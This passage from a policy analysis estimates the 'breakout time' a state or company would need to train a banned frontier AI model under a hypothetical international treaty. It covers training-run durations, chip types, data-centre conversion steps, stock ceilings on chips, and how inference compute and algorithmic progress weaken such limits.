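| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 14.5 days | 4.8 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 38 days | 13 days |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 145 days | 48 days |

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers have probably done larger runs since. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The 1.3 × 10²⁷ in the table is an online commentator's informal estimate for Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos 5, based on the likely hardware. Neither figure comes from a developer. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June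 2027, notes that companies often keep the exact totals secret.

Published estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the company's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but thinks the true figure could be from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Running time is proportional to the size of the run, so an estimate of how long it would take to repeat that run would have the same ninefold range.

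Another weakness of using 5 × 10²⁶ as the banned run is that a model of roughly that size already exists. A government that broke an agreement just to reproduce it would take a large risk for something it could perhaps have used legally. To get a model clearly beyond the permitted ones, it would need better algorithms, a larger run or both. The 15-day figure is therefore best treated as a unit to be scaled to the size of the run. If an analyst thinks a dangerous model would take ten times as much computation as Grok 4, the running time on the same fleet is about 145 days.

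### How far the inputs could move the result

A second Epoch AI estimate, from a separate analysis of the resources used to train Grok 4, provides a partial check on the 15 days. It puts the computing time at 246 million H100-hours, which one million H100s would complete in 246 hours, or just over ten days. This is shorter because the two estimates together imply that each chip performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 56% utilisation at 16-bit precision. xAI may have trained efficiently or used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, but the estimates may also be inaccurate. Both rely largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

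Scher and colleagues calculate what someone could do with the 16 H100s that their draft leaves unmonitored. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. The 16 chips would then reach the 10²² threshold in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Under the same assumptions, the example fleet's running time is just under six days.

Reinforcement learning could make the run much slower. One informal estimate puts its utilisation at a quarter to a third of what developers achieve in pretraining, the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. If the entire run were reinforcement learning at 10 to 13% utilisation, the example fleet would need 43 to 58 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An actual run would probably mix the two, so it would take longer than pretraining alone but less time than reinforcement learning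 alone.

Together, these assumptions about precision and utilisation give a range of about six to 58 days for the same fleet and run. The size of a dangerous run is much more uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Until that size is better known, measuring utilisation more precisely would not improve the estimate much.

The formula is also accurate only if all the chips can work on one run. Chips spread across several data centres, or joined by a slow network, would achieve lower utilisation and might not be able to train a single large model at all. Figures for a single site avoid part of this problem. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month at 16-bit precision. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin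 to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which used about as much computation as GPT-4, took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Based on that figure, the largest site in 2025 would have needed about seven weeks for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while Fairwater would need about four days. By late 2027, then, one data centre could have a shorter running time than the whole example fleet.

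### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Writers on AI policy often compare computing power with uranium, but they disagree about what chips correspond to in the nuclear process. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing power and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants. They point out that both technologies need large investments, can produce useful or harmful things, and have a numerical measure of quality, such as operations per watt or the level of enrichment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens chips to uranium and training to enrichment. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to track advanced AI chips and keep them from rogue actors, as they do with enriched uranium.

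Any of these versions will do for controlling sales and smuggling, since chips and uranium are both physical goods that governments can track. The September 2026 proposal argues that chips should be easier to control than uranium. Makers of centrifuge parts usually have competitors in other countries, but only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, and each costs $200 million to $400 million. Controls on that supply could stop a country from enlarging its fleet, but they would not slow a training run on chips it already has.

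For calculating breakout time, a chip is much more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the work and isn't used up. The closest match for partly enriched uranium is the weights of existing models. The difference between weights and uranium is the biggest weakness in the comparison.

Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't verify a stock of trained models in a similar way, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied. An owner who deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy, and one copy is enough to restore it. This is a serious problem for any agreement modelled on the Iran deal, because the limit on enriched uranium lengthened Iran's breakout time more than the limit on centrifuges did. Inspectors under an AI agreement could count chips about as well as inspectors in Iran counted centrifuges, but they would be much less sure which trained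 models an owner still had.

If the violator steals or secretly keeps a model that is already dangerous, breakout time falls to the time it takes to copy the file and start running it. If the violator has only a model that is a good starting point for training, it still needs a training run, but a shorter one. The September proposal's requirement to destroy weights would therefore work best for models that few people have been able to copy, and not at all for those already released to the public.

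Iran would have needed more uranium, and so more time, for each additional bomb, but after one successful training run, a violator can run as many copies of the model as its chips will support. The chips that trained the model can also run it, or start training the next one without another conversion. A failed run would delay the violator, but developers save copies of the weights during training and can often resume from one of them.

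The September proposal also argues that AI progress speeds up as it approaches the danger level, because better models help researchers build their successors. On this view, getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. The proposal contrasts this with uranium, where each pound takes the same work to enrich.

That contrast is only partly right, because the last stage of enrichment is also relatively quick. But physicists can calculate exactly how much work remains at every level of enrichment, and partly enriched uranium does not make the centrifuges spin faster. No one can do the equivalent calculation for AI, where each advance may also change how fast the next one comes.

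Suppose a dangerous capability is four research steps away and each step takes nine months at the current pace. A violator would need three years if research did not accelerate, about 22 months if each step took two thirds as long as the one before, and about 17 months if each took half as long. The first step takes nine months in all three cases, so negotiators could not tell from the early pace which case they were in.

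There is some evidence that researchers at AI companies are using AI much more. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports an October 2026 finding that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. But researchers could use twice as much AI without making discoveries twice as fast.

If an agreement defines a banned run in FLOP, faster research has little effect on the running time. Better software might raise utilisation, but the same chips still have to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The effect could be large if the endpoint is a capability instead, because better algorithms reduce the size of the run needed, and AI that did more of the research would shorten the experiments beforehand.

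### Capability without a training run

A developer can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it do more computation on each question. For example, OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason step by step, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the model's performance improved when OpenAI's engineers gave it more time, and so more computation, to reason. The extra computation happens during inference and leaves the weights unchanged.

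The simplest method is to let the model try repeatedly. If a model solves a type of problem on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 attempts, the chance is more than 99%, but this takes 100 times as much computation as a single attempt. Repetition helps only if the model has some chance of finding the solution and someone can tell which answer is correct. Checking is easy for many programming and mathematics problems, but much harder for a business plan or a biological experiment.

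*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI at the inference stage, describes a loophole in rules based on training computation. A developer can keep a model below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and still get frontier-level performance by letting it make repeated attempts or reason for longer, combining several models' answers, or adding software that lets it work through long tasks. An inference fleet is already equipped for all of this. Its owner could stop serving a billion people and use the same chips for a million selected tasks, giving each task a thousand times the computation each person had received.

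If extra inference alone were enough to reach a dangerous capability, breakout time would be undefined, because no banned run would take place. The owner might not have broken MIRI's training limits, which apply to processes that change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models such as o1 are early signs of a shift away from reliance on large training runs, but think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. Any estimate of the time needed to reach a capability therefore depends heavily on how far extra inference can substitute for training. This matters less for an estimate of the time needed to reach a FLOP total, though that total may be the wrong endpoint if inference can replace much of the training.

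A developer could also use a great deal of inference computation to find good answers, then train a model on them with relatively few operations. MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning, but it is less clear whether it covers answers generated beforehand and stored as data. If inspectors counted only the final stage, the developer might stay below the limit even though the whole process had used far more computation.

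*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre that argues for limits on AI development, proposes a stricter count that would include the computation used to prepare a model's training data. If another AI produced some of that data, the total would also include the computation used to generate it, and so on back to a point where a person had significantly changed the material. This would make the loophole harder to use, but inspectors would have to trace where the training data came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

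Counting more of the computation would also change which period the formula measures. Suppose a developer used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to generate answers and 10²⁶ FLOP to train on them. A narrow count would leave out the initial period of apparently ordinary inference, and the example fleet would finish the banned run in about three days. Under Aguirre's count, the run would begin when the fleet started generating answers and would take about 15 days at the same utilisation. The developer would get the model on the same day either way, but inspectors using the broader count would have about 12 more days to recognise the breach, if they could tell that the answers were meant for training.

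## Which chips can train, and what switching a data centre over involves

Some chips in an inference fleet train slowly, and at least one recent design is practically useless for training. Even good training chips may be in a data centre that lacks the network a large run needs, and adding one would take time.

### What training needs that inference does not

A chip answers a prompt with forward passes, each of which runs the text through the model to produce the next piece. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The result is the gradient, a list of suggested corrections, one for each weight. The training software also stores an optimiser state, a running record of earlier gradients used to calculate how far to move each weight.

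With these extra numbers, a common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory for each weight, while inference often needs only one. A model with a trillion weights therefore takes about 1 terabyte to run and 16 terabytes to train. By the figures in Nvidia's *Data Center Architecture*, the GPUs in one GB200 rack have about 13 terabytes of memory between them. That rack could serve several copies of the model to customers but couldn't hold one in training. The newer GB300 rack has about 21 terabytes, just enough to hold one copy in training.

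Training also requires chips across many racks to exchange data. Groups of chips work through different examples, and at each step they normally have to combine their gradients before any group can continue. Chips that answer prompts need to exchange data only with the others holding the same copy of the model.

During inference, chips do much less arithmetic than they could, because they spend most of their time fetching the weights and the earlier conversation from memory. Somala's *Ban the H20* puts GPU utilisation at about 10% when generating text and 30 to 50% when training, so the same fleet could do three to five times as much arithmetic in training. This might cause trouble in a building whose designers sized the power and cooling for inference.

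Advertised speeds can mislead too, because they may refer to 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists one GB200 GPU at 10,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, 5,000 with 8-bit and 2,500 with 16-bit. Inference often works well with 4-bit numbers, but training usually needs 8 or 16 bits, because coarse rounding wipes out small corrections to the weights. Using the 4-bit speed in the formula could therefore give a running time only a quarter as long as the real one.

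Software is a weaker barrier because PyTorch and JAX, the standard tools for building models, handle both training and inference, and run on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

### General chips, inference chips and the H20

The table compares six chips that companies use for inference. An LPU, or language processing unit, is an accelerator that Nvidia builds with technology licensed from the startup Groq.

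| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | Use in a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | Good |
| Nvidia GB200 (one GPU) | 186 GB | 8 TB/s | Good |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | Possible, but slow |
| Google TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | Designed for it |
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | Possible, less efficient |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | Impractical |

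Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with American export controls that limited a chip's arithmetic speed but not its memory. It is rated at 148 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, about 15% of the H100's speed. But its memory is larger and faster, and Somala reports that it can generate text 20% faster than an H100. Relative to the H100, the H20 is therefore about eight times better at inference than at training.

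A fleet of H20s could therefore look much more threatening than it is. In 2025, IFP, an American think tank, urged the US government to block an order of 1.3 million H20s for three Chinese companies, noting that this was over six times as many chips as in xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster. But the order's total arithmetic throughput equals that of only about 195,000 H100s, roughly the same as Colossus. At 40% utilisation, the chips would take about 75 days to complete the banned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Measuring a fleet in H100-equivalents, rather than by chips or customers served, accounts for the H20's slower arithmetic.

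Slow chips can still train a large model. IFP infers from Tencent's reports that the company probably trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. US rules barred these chips from supercomputers, which in practice meant clusters of more than about 2,700 H20s. IFP calculated that a cluster below that limit would have needed at least four months to train Hunyuan-Large, so it suspected that Tencent had built a larger one. Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports violated the supercomputer rule. Even a cluster of 2,700 H20s would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about ten weeks.

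In April 2026 Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which Tom's Hardware describes as the first such split in the TPU's history. The 8i has more memory than the 8t and, according to Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 80% of its peak speed at 4-bit precision. They write that both systems support all stages of AI development and that existing JAX and PyTorch code will run on either. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, also notes that both chips can run various workloads.

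The greatest obstacle to training on the 8i may be how Google connects the chips. Google links up to 1,152 of them in a pod, compared with 9,600 of the 8t in a superpod. Google's new Virgo network can also join more than 134,000 of the 8t. Anyone training a large model on the 8i would have to divide the work among many more pods and might not have as fast a network between them.

Nvidia's Groq-based accelerator is much more clearly an inference-only chip. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) dates the chip's announcement to March 2026, and by August Nvidia had the rack-sized version, the Groq 3 LPX, in full production. According to Nvidia's product page, each LPU has only 500 megabytes of very fast memory, and a rack holds 256 LPUs, for a total of 128 gigabytes. It would therefore take 125 racks just to store the 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight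 model. The owner would also need software for the backward pass.

A site with LPX racks would probably also have training chips, because Nvidia designed the LPX to work beside its Vera Rubin GPU racks. The GPUs process the user's text, and the LPUs speed up the reply. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin rack as the "flexible, general-purpose" part of the system in its technical introduction to the LPX.

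### Whether the fleet is becoming less interchangeable

These announcements suggest that hardware is starting to specialise, though not steadily. In 2025 Nvidia promoted another inference chip, the Rubin CPX, for reading long prompts. By March 2026 Nvidia had removed it from its roadmap, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). The TPU 8i can still train, and the LPX supplements general GPUs instead of replacing them.

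The H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million of them, predate both the LPX and the TPU 8i. For estimates made in 2026 or 2027, it is reasonable to assume that nearly all the chips in a large fleet can train models.

Negotiators could try to speed up specialisation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list inference-only chips among the technologies that developers would need to start on early. They suggest that inspectors could skip sites incapable of large training runs. But they warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might train a model together, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites.

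If every chip sold from now on were useless for training and the total stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, general chips would make up about 38% of the stock after one year and 15% after two. But their number would fall only as they wore out, so breakout time would stop shrinking without becoming much longer. Old chips may also stay in service for a long time, since Somala estimates that a GPU one generation old can deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's inference performance.

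### The backend and frontend networks

Besides the fast links inside each rack, a modern Nvidia data centre has two networks that matter for conversion. The backend network connects GPUs in different racks and carries gradients during training. The frontend network connects the racks to storage and the outside world, so it carries prompts, answers and files.

A rack has roughly 4 terabytes per second of backend capacity and 1 of frontend capacity, but the speeds depend on the model. Nvidia's network card specifications imply 3.6 terabytes per second for the backend and 1.8 for the frontend in a GB200 rack, and 7.2 and 0.9 in a GB300 rack. Another Nvidia GB300 design has 1.8 terabytes per second of frontend capacity. The backend cards for Vera Rubin support up to 14.4 terabytes per second per rack.

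Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture* recommends the backend for training and calls it optional for a site that does only inference. But the same design suits both uses, so an operator who follows it will have a site wired for training. Operators may also want the backend for serving very large models. Many of these are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, and those parts may be on different chips. There is no public count of inference sites that have a backend.

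Removing the backend would not necessarily prevent training. At 16-bit precision, the gradient of a trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes. A rack could send that in half a second over a backend running at 4 terabytes per second, or in two seconds over a frontend running at 1. If each training step also involved ten seconds of calculation, using the frontend would make the run only about 14% longer. This estimate leaves out other traffic between chips and assumes that the switches beyond the rack can carry the full load, so the real delay could be much greater. Still, an agreement that removed the backend would also have to restrict the frontend to reliably slow a run.

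TPUs don't fit this description well, because Google's fastest links extend far beyond a rack. If inspectors removed the network between superpods, each would still contain 9,600 connected TPU 8t chips. If these chips run a quarter as fast at 16-bit precision as at 4-bit, as the GB200 does, one superpod would equal about 30,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could pass MIRI's limit in less than a day, though a run the size of Grok 4 would take about 16 months.

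### The steps in order

An operator can stop using chips to serve customers within hours by sending them no new requests and letting current requests finish. It would probably have to cut off many customers, unless it had spare capacity. A cloud company might also have to seize chips it had rented to other firms.

**Connecting the backend.** If the network is in place, engineers need only enable it and change its settings. If inspectors removed it, engineers would have to install it again. Nvidia specifies 44 switches and 2,304 cables for eight GB300 racks, which hold 576 GPUs. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the example fleet of 1 million H100-equivalents would have 400,000 GPUs and need roughly 31,000 switches and 1.6 million cables. These figures leave out the extra layer of switches that very large sites require. If each cable took ten minutes to install and test, 1,000 technicians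 working ten hours a day would finish in about four weeks.

**Attaching storage and data.** Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* shows a reference training cluster with one network for GPU traffic and another shared by storage and management. An inference site already needs some storage for model weights, but training also requires space for the dataset and for saved copies of the model. A text dataset of 100 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, takes about 400 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could deliver in nine hours. Video takes up much more space. Google mentions datasets of a hundred petabytes for its new TPUs, and moving that much over the same connection would take about three months.

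Copying the training software to every machine takes hours. The engineers then have to decide how to divide the model among the chips and adjust the software to suit the site's network. That work could take weeks if they start from nothing, but perhaps a day if they have already trained on similar equipment.

Chips that have served customers for months are past the period when new hardware often breaks, but their links to other racks may never have carried a full load. SemiAnalysis reports that high failure rates, especially in networking, make it hard to get good utilisation from clusters of 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU and its connections failed once in ten years on average, such a cluster would have about 27 failures a day. During inference, a broken chip usually affects only the copy of the model it helps run, but during training it can stop the whole run until the software works around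 the fault or restarts from a saved checkpoint. Engineers switching a data centre to training therefore have to find the weakest parts early and keep spares nearby.

### Colossus as a benchmark

The fastest well-documented construction of a large training cluster is xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. Fortune (2024) reported Elon Musk's claim that the company brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish". Nvidia (2024), which supplied the chips and network, gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 GPUs in roughly 92 more days.

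Both companies had an interest in making the project sound impressive. In September 2024, TechRadar reported doubts about how many of the chips were running, since such clusters take time to debug and xAI still had to secure enough power. The 19-day figure may also refer to a run that began on only some of the chips.

Even so, 122 days is a useful upper bound for converting a site of that size, because xAI had to fit out an empty industrial building with power, cooling and racks, which an inference site already has. A less capable builder could take longer, and Nvidia says systems this large typically take many months to years. The example fleet is also ten times as large as the first Colossus. If it occupied ten such sites, converting them all at the same time would require ten times as many technicians and parts as converting one.

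The 19 days xAI took to move in racks, connect them and start training are more relevant to a site that already has its network. An owner who can skip the moving and cabling should need less time, if the engineers are equally skilled.

### Three estimates of conversion time

The table applies these benchmarks to a well-funded owner with experienced engineers. The times are rough judgements, because nobody has published a test of such a conversion. They assume that storage and software work proceeds alongside any cabling.

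| Step | Site wired for training | Site without its backend, parts at hand | Site built only for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take chips off customer service | up to 1 day | up to 1 day | up to 1 day |
| Connect or enable the backend | 1–2 days | 2–6 weeks | 2–4 months |
| Attach storage and data | during network work | during cabling | during cabling |
| Load and adjust software | 1 day | during cabling | during cabling |
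| Test and replace failures | 3–10 days | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| **Conversion time** | **5–14 days** | **3–9 weeks** | **2.5–5 months** |
| With 14.5 days of running time | 20–29 days | 5–11 weeks | 3–5.5 months |

The estimate for the site without its backend depends heavily on where the switches, cables and network cards are. It is based on their being in storage nearby, a situation similar to that of Iran's stored centrifuges. If inspectors had shipped the parts abroad or destroyed them, the owner might wait months for replacements. If nobody had restricted the frontend, the owner could start a slower run on it within days and perhaps never restore the backend.

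The figures for a site built only for inference assume general GPUs in a building that never had a backend network. The owner would have to order network equipment and find room for it, and might need more power. Using the ordinary Ethernet already there could save time but would hurt performance. Nvidia reports that Colossus achieved 95% data throughput with its specialised Ethernet and says standard Ethernet delivers only 60% at that scale. Nvidia sells the specialised version, so the real gap may be smaller. If the site contained mainly LPUs, conversion would make little sense, and the owner would have to replace the chips.

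Scattered chips are also harder to switch to training. Somala cites an Alibaba Cloud researcher who observed that many of China's claimed clusters of 10,000 GPUs are disconnected groups, in different places or of different models. These groups can serve customers well, but new cables inside each building would not turn them into one cluster. Conversion could therefore take China longer than it would take an American company with the same number of H100-equivalents.

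A real fleet would probably include several of these types of site, and the owner could start training before the slowest were ready. Suppose 40% of the example fleet is ready after ten days and the rest after 40. If the owner waited for every chip, the run would finish on about day 55. If the owner started with the first 40% and added the others when they were ready, it would finish on about day 43. With only the first 40%, it would finish on day 46, so adding the other 60% of the example fleet would save only about three days.

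For that reason, the research chips already in training networks matter out of proportion to their number. If an agreement only required owners to use these chips for inference, the owners could start a banned run in about a week or two. Under Plan A, where training continues, converting the chips would take almost no time.

### Preparations that might be legal

An owner could do much of this work before breaking any rule. MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could test its software on 1,000 H100-equivalents for about seven hours at 40% utilisation, then repeat the test with other settings. These tests would reveal most programming errors, but not the failures that appear only when 100,000 chips work together.

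The developer could also collect text and keep it in the storage that its inference service already uses. Spare switches and cables are normal supplies for any large data centre. An operator could practise moving customers between sites, which every cloud company needs to do when equipment fails, and it could justify testing the backend at full load by saying that its largest models need it. If it already used reinforcement learning in permitted runs, it would also have experience generating rollouts on its inference chips.

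An agreement could ban some of these preparations, for instance by limiting spare backend parts or requiring an owner to show that a model needs the network between racks. Stopping engineers from writing software or planning a conversion on paper would be much harder. A careful violator might therefore need little more than the minimum times in the table. At a site already wired for training, the first step that clearly looked wrong to inspectors might come only five days before the run began.

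## Stock ceilings: how small a fleet would have to be

The owner of a data centre already wired for training might need only days to convert it, so most of the breakout time would have to come from the run itself. The most direct way to lengthen a run is to allow fewer chips. Rearranging the running-time formula gives the largest fleet that would still need a chosen time T:

N = C / (T × s × u)

For the banned run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year at 40% utilisation, a fleet could have no more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents. This ceiling is 4% of the example fleet and less than 0.3% of the chips that now serve models worldwide. The table gives ceilings for other running times and for a run ten times as large.

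| Running time | Ceiling for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | People served | Ceiling for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 480,000 | 570 million | 4.8 million | 5.7 billion |
| 6 months | 79,000 | 93 million | 790,000 | 930 million |
| 1 year | 40,000 | 47 million | 400,000 | 470 million |
| 3 years | 13,000 | 16 million | 130,000 | 160 million |

The numbers of people served are rough. They are based on the assumption that OpenAI served about a billion people with half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,200 people per H100-equivalent used. Someone who has an AI agent work on a program for hours uses far more compute than the average user, so a fleet that ran mostly agents would serve many fewer people.

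The size of the dangerous run matters most. If the run takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a fleet small enough to give governments a six-month margin could still serve nearly a billion people. If it takes a tenth of that, a fleet with the same margin could serve fewer than 100 million.

The other inputs move the ceiling less. The one-year ceiling of 40,000 falls to 16,000 with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, and rises to between 120,000 and 160,000 if the whole run is reinforcement learning at 10 to 13% utilisation. Two weeks of conversion time would raise the one-year ceiling by only 4% but nearly double the one-month ceiling, because the violator would have just 16 days left for the run.

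Counting in H100-equivalents also gives owners a reason to buy chips that are better at inference than at training. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but generates text 20% faster. Under a ceiling of 40,000 H100-equivalents, an owner could hold about 270,000 H20s. These could generate as much text as 320,000 H100s, enough for nearly 400 million people, with the same one-year running time. The real gain would be smaller because reading long prompts takes a lot of arithmetic, but even a threefold gain would make a tight ceiling much easier to accept.

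### A ceiling for each owner or for each state

The September 2026 proposal for a pause would limit how many chips any one owner may hold. This would stop a company from breaking out alone, but it would do little to stop a government. If 875 American owners each held 40,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 35 million, each would need a year to do the banned run alone. A government that seized all the chips and could make them work together would need about ten hours.

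A ceiling of 40,000 for each state would close that gap, but the United States would have to give up about 99.9% of its chips and China about 99%. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, the American chips above the ceiling would be worth about $1 trillion, though newer chips cost less for the same speed. The remaining chips could serve about one in seven Americans, or one in thirty people in China.

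Equal ceilings would give the two countries equal breakout times, but the United States would lose far more hardware than China. Ceilings proportional to each country's current stock would make China's breakout time about seven times as long as that of the United States, and China would be unlikely to accept that.

Negotiators could instead restrict how companies use their chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, suggested such a rule in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American developers would have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks the split is now about even. He guesses the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%, and says officials could check compliance fairly easily. But the rule would not lengthen breakout time, because a developer that broke it would still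 have all its chips.

### Registering clusters and controlling production

Nobody can enforce a ceiling on the stock of chips without an inventory. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would create an inventory, but the draft sets no ceiling on the total stock, so it relies on inspectors to see what the chips are doing.

If negotiators added a ceiling, they would also have to count the small clusters. An owner with 2,500 separate clusters of 16 H100s would have 40,000 in total, enough to complete the banned run in a year if the clusters could be used together for training. The H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, which many companies and most governments could afford.

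New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that registering only new chips as they leave the factory would not be enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The ceiling calculation supports them. An inventory that missed one in 500 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would leave out 40,000. Scher and colleagues also think voluntary registration would fail, since China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

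The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, has a draft treaty with notes on controlling chip production. The supply chain has few enough companies to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips need. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in these chips. The notes suggest that inspectors start with the memory makers and processor plants, then follow the chips through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

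The draft treaty presumes that members may buy AI chips but makes no such presumption for the machines that make them. Chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. A country could join the treaty, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. A ceiling is especially vulnerable to this because the country could stay within its limit until it left.

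The notes also discuss banning all production of new AI chips, in case governments can't monitor chipmaking or prevent smuggling. Inspectors would still have to check that the factories had closed or were making something else, and people would lose any benefits from those chips. The treaty therefore allows production to continue under monitoring.

A ban on producing new chips would also take years to reduce the stock, because so much of it is new. If the stock had been growing 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of the chips would be less than a year old when production stopped. If every chip lasted five years, 85% would still be working after three years and 62% after four. In the meantime, the ban would only stop breakout time from getting shorter, unless owners gave up chips they already had.

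### Chips switched off under inspection

Owners would more readily stop using chips if they could keep them in storage, as Iran did with its spare centrifuges. Stored chips count in full toward a breakout estimate once they are running again, so storage protects other countries only for as long as a restart takes.

Suppose the owner of the example fleet keeps the permitted 40,000 H100-equivalents running and stores the other 960,000. The running chips alone could complete the banned run in a year. If the owner can restart the stored chips in a week, the breakout time falls to about 21 days. It is 72 days if the restart takes two months, and 189 if it takes six. The stored chips shorten the breakout time unless restarting them takes about as long as the permitted fleet would need to finish the run alone.

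How long that takes depends on what inspectors do to the chips. If they cut the power and seal the doors, engineers could probably undo it in days. If they also remove the network between racks but leave the parts nearby, reinstalling it might take two to six weeks. Moving the chips to a warehouse would add time, though xAI claims to have fitted out Colossus in 122 days. None of these steps would delay a well-prepared state for a year. Analysts of the Iran deal also struggled to find a lasting way to disable centrifuges.

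Storage would also make a restart easier to detect, which these times don't show. Engineers can prepare a working data centre for training while it still serves customers, but inspectors who visit a sealed hall would see that somebody had reopened it, so they would have warning for most of the restart time.

Plan A includes a remote version of the same idea. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. If this lock holds, a chip that has stopped receiving codes adds nothing to a breakout, but if the owner has secretly found a way round it, the chip counts in full and no restart gives warning. Kokotajlo acknowledges the risk of a hack or a back door, and so also proposes a physical safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada.

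Plan A also lets countries keep some chips in cold storage, where their rivals can't destroy them. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, these stocks match what each country had before the deal, with about 80% in the United States, 8% in China and 12% elsewhere. The stocks would reassure each government that it could recover from a collapse, but they would also keep breakout time very short. The 35 million H100-equivalents that the United States probably already has could complete the banned run within a day of returning to service.

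### How better algorithms weaken a ceiling

A ceiling in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, because each one uses up more of the allowance, but not for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), assume that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fleet that needs a year for a dangerous run today would need only four months for an equivalent run a year from now.

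To keep the margin at one year, governments would have to cut the ceiling from 40,000 to about 13,000 after one year, 4,400 after two and 1,500 after three. After seven years it would be 18, close to the size at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring today. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too. They doubt that governments could monitor such computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

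Algorithmic progress also shortens long margins, because a violator can gain by waiting. A fleet that needs three years for the run today could wait 13 months for better algorithms and then finish in 11, for a total of two years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year margin shrinks to about three years, while a one-year margin hardly changes. If the violator can get the new algorithms, very low ceilings provide much less time than the formula suggests.

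The table shows how fast a one-year margin would shrink at different rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Margin after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Ceiling that restores one year, after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
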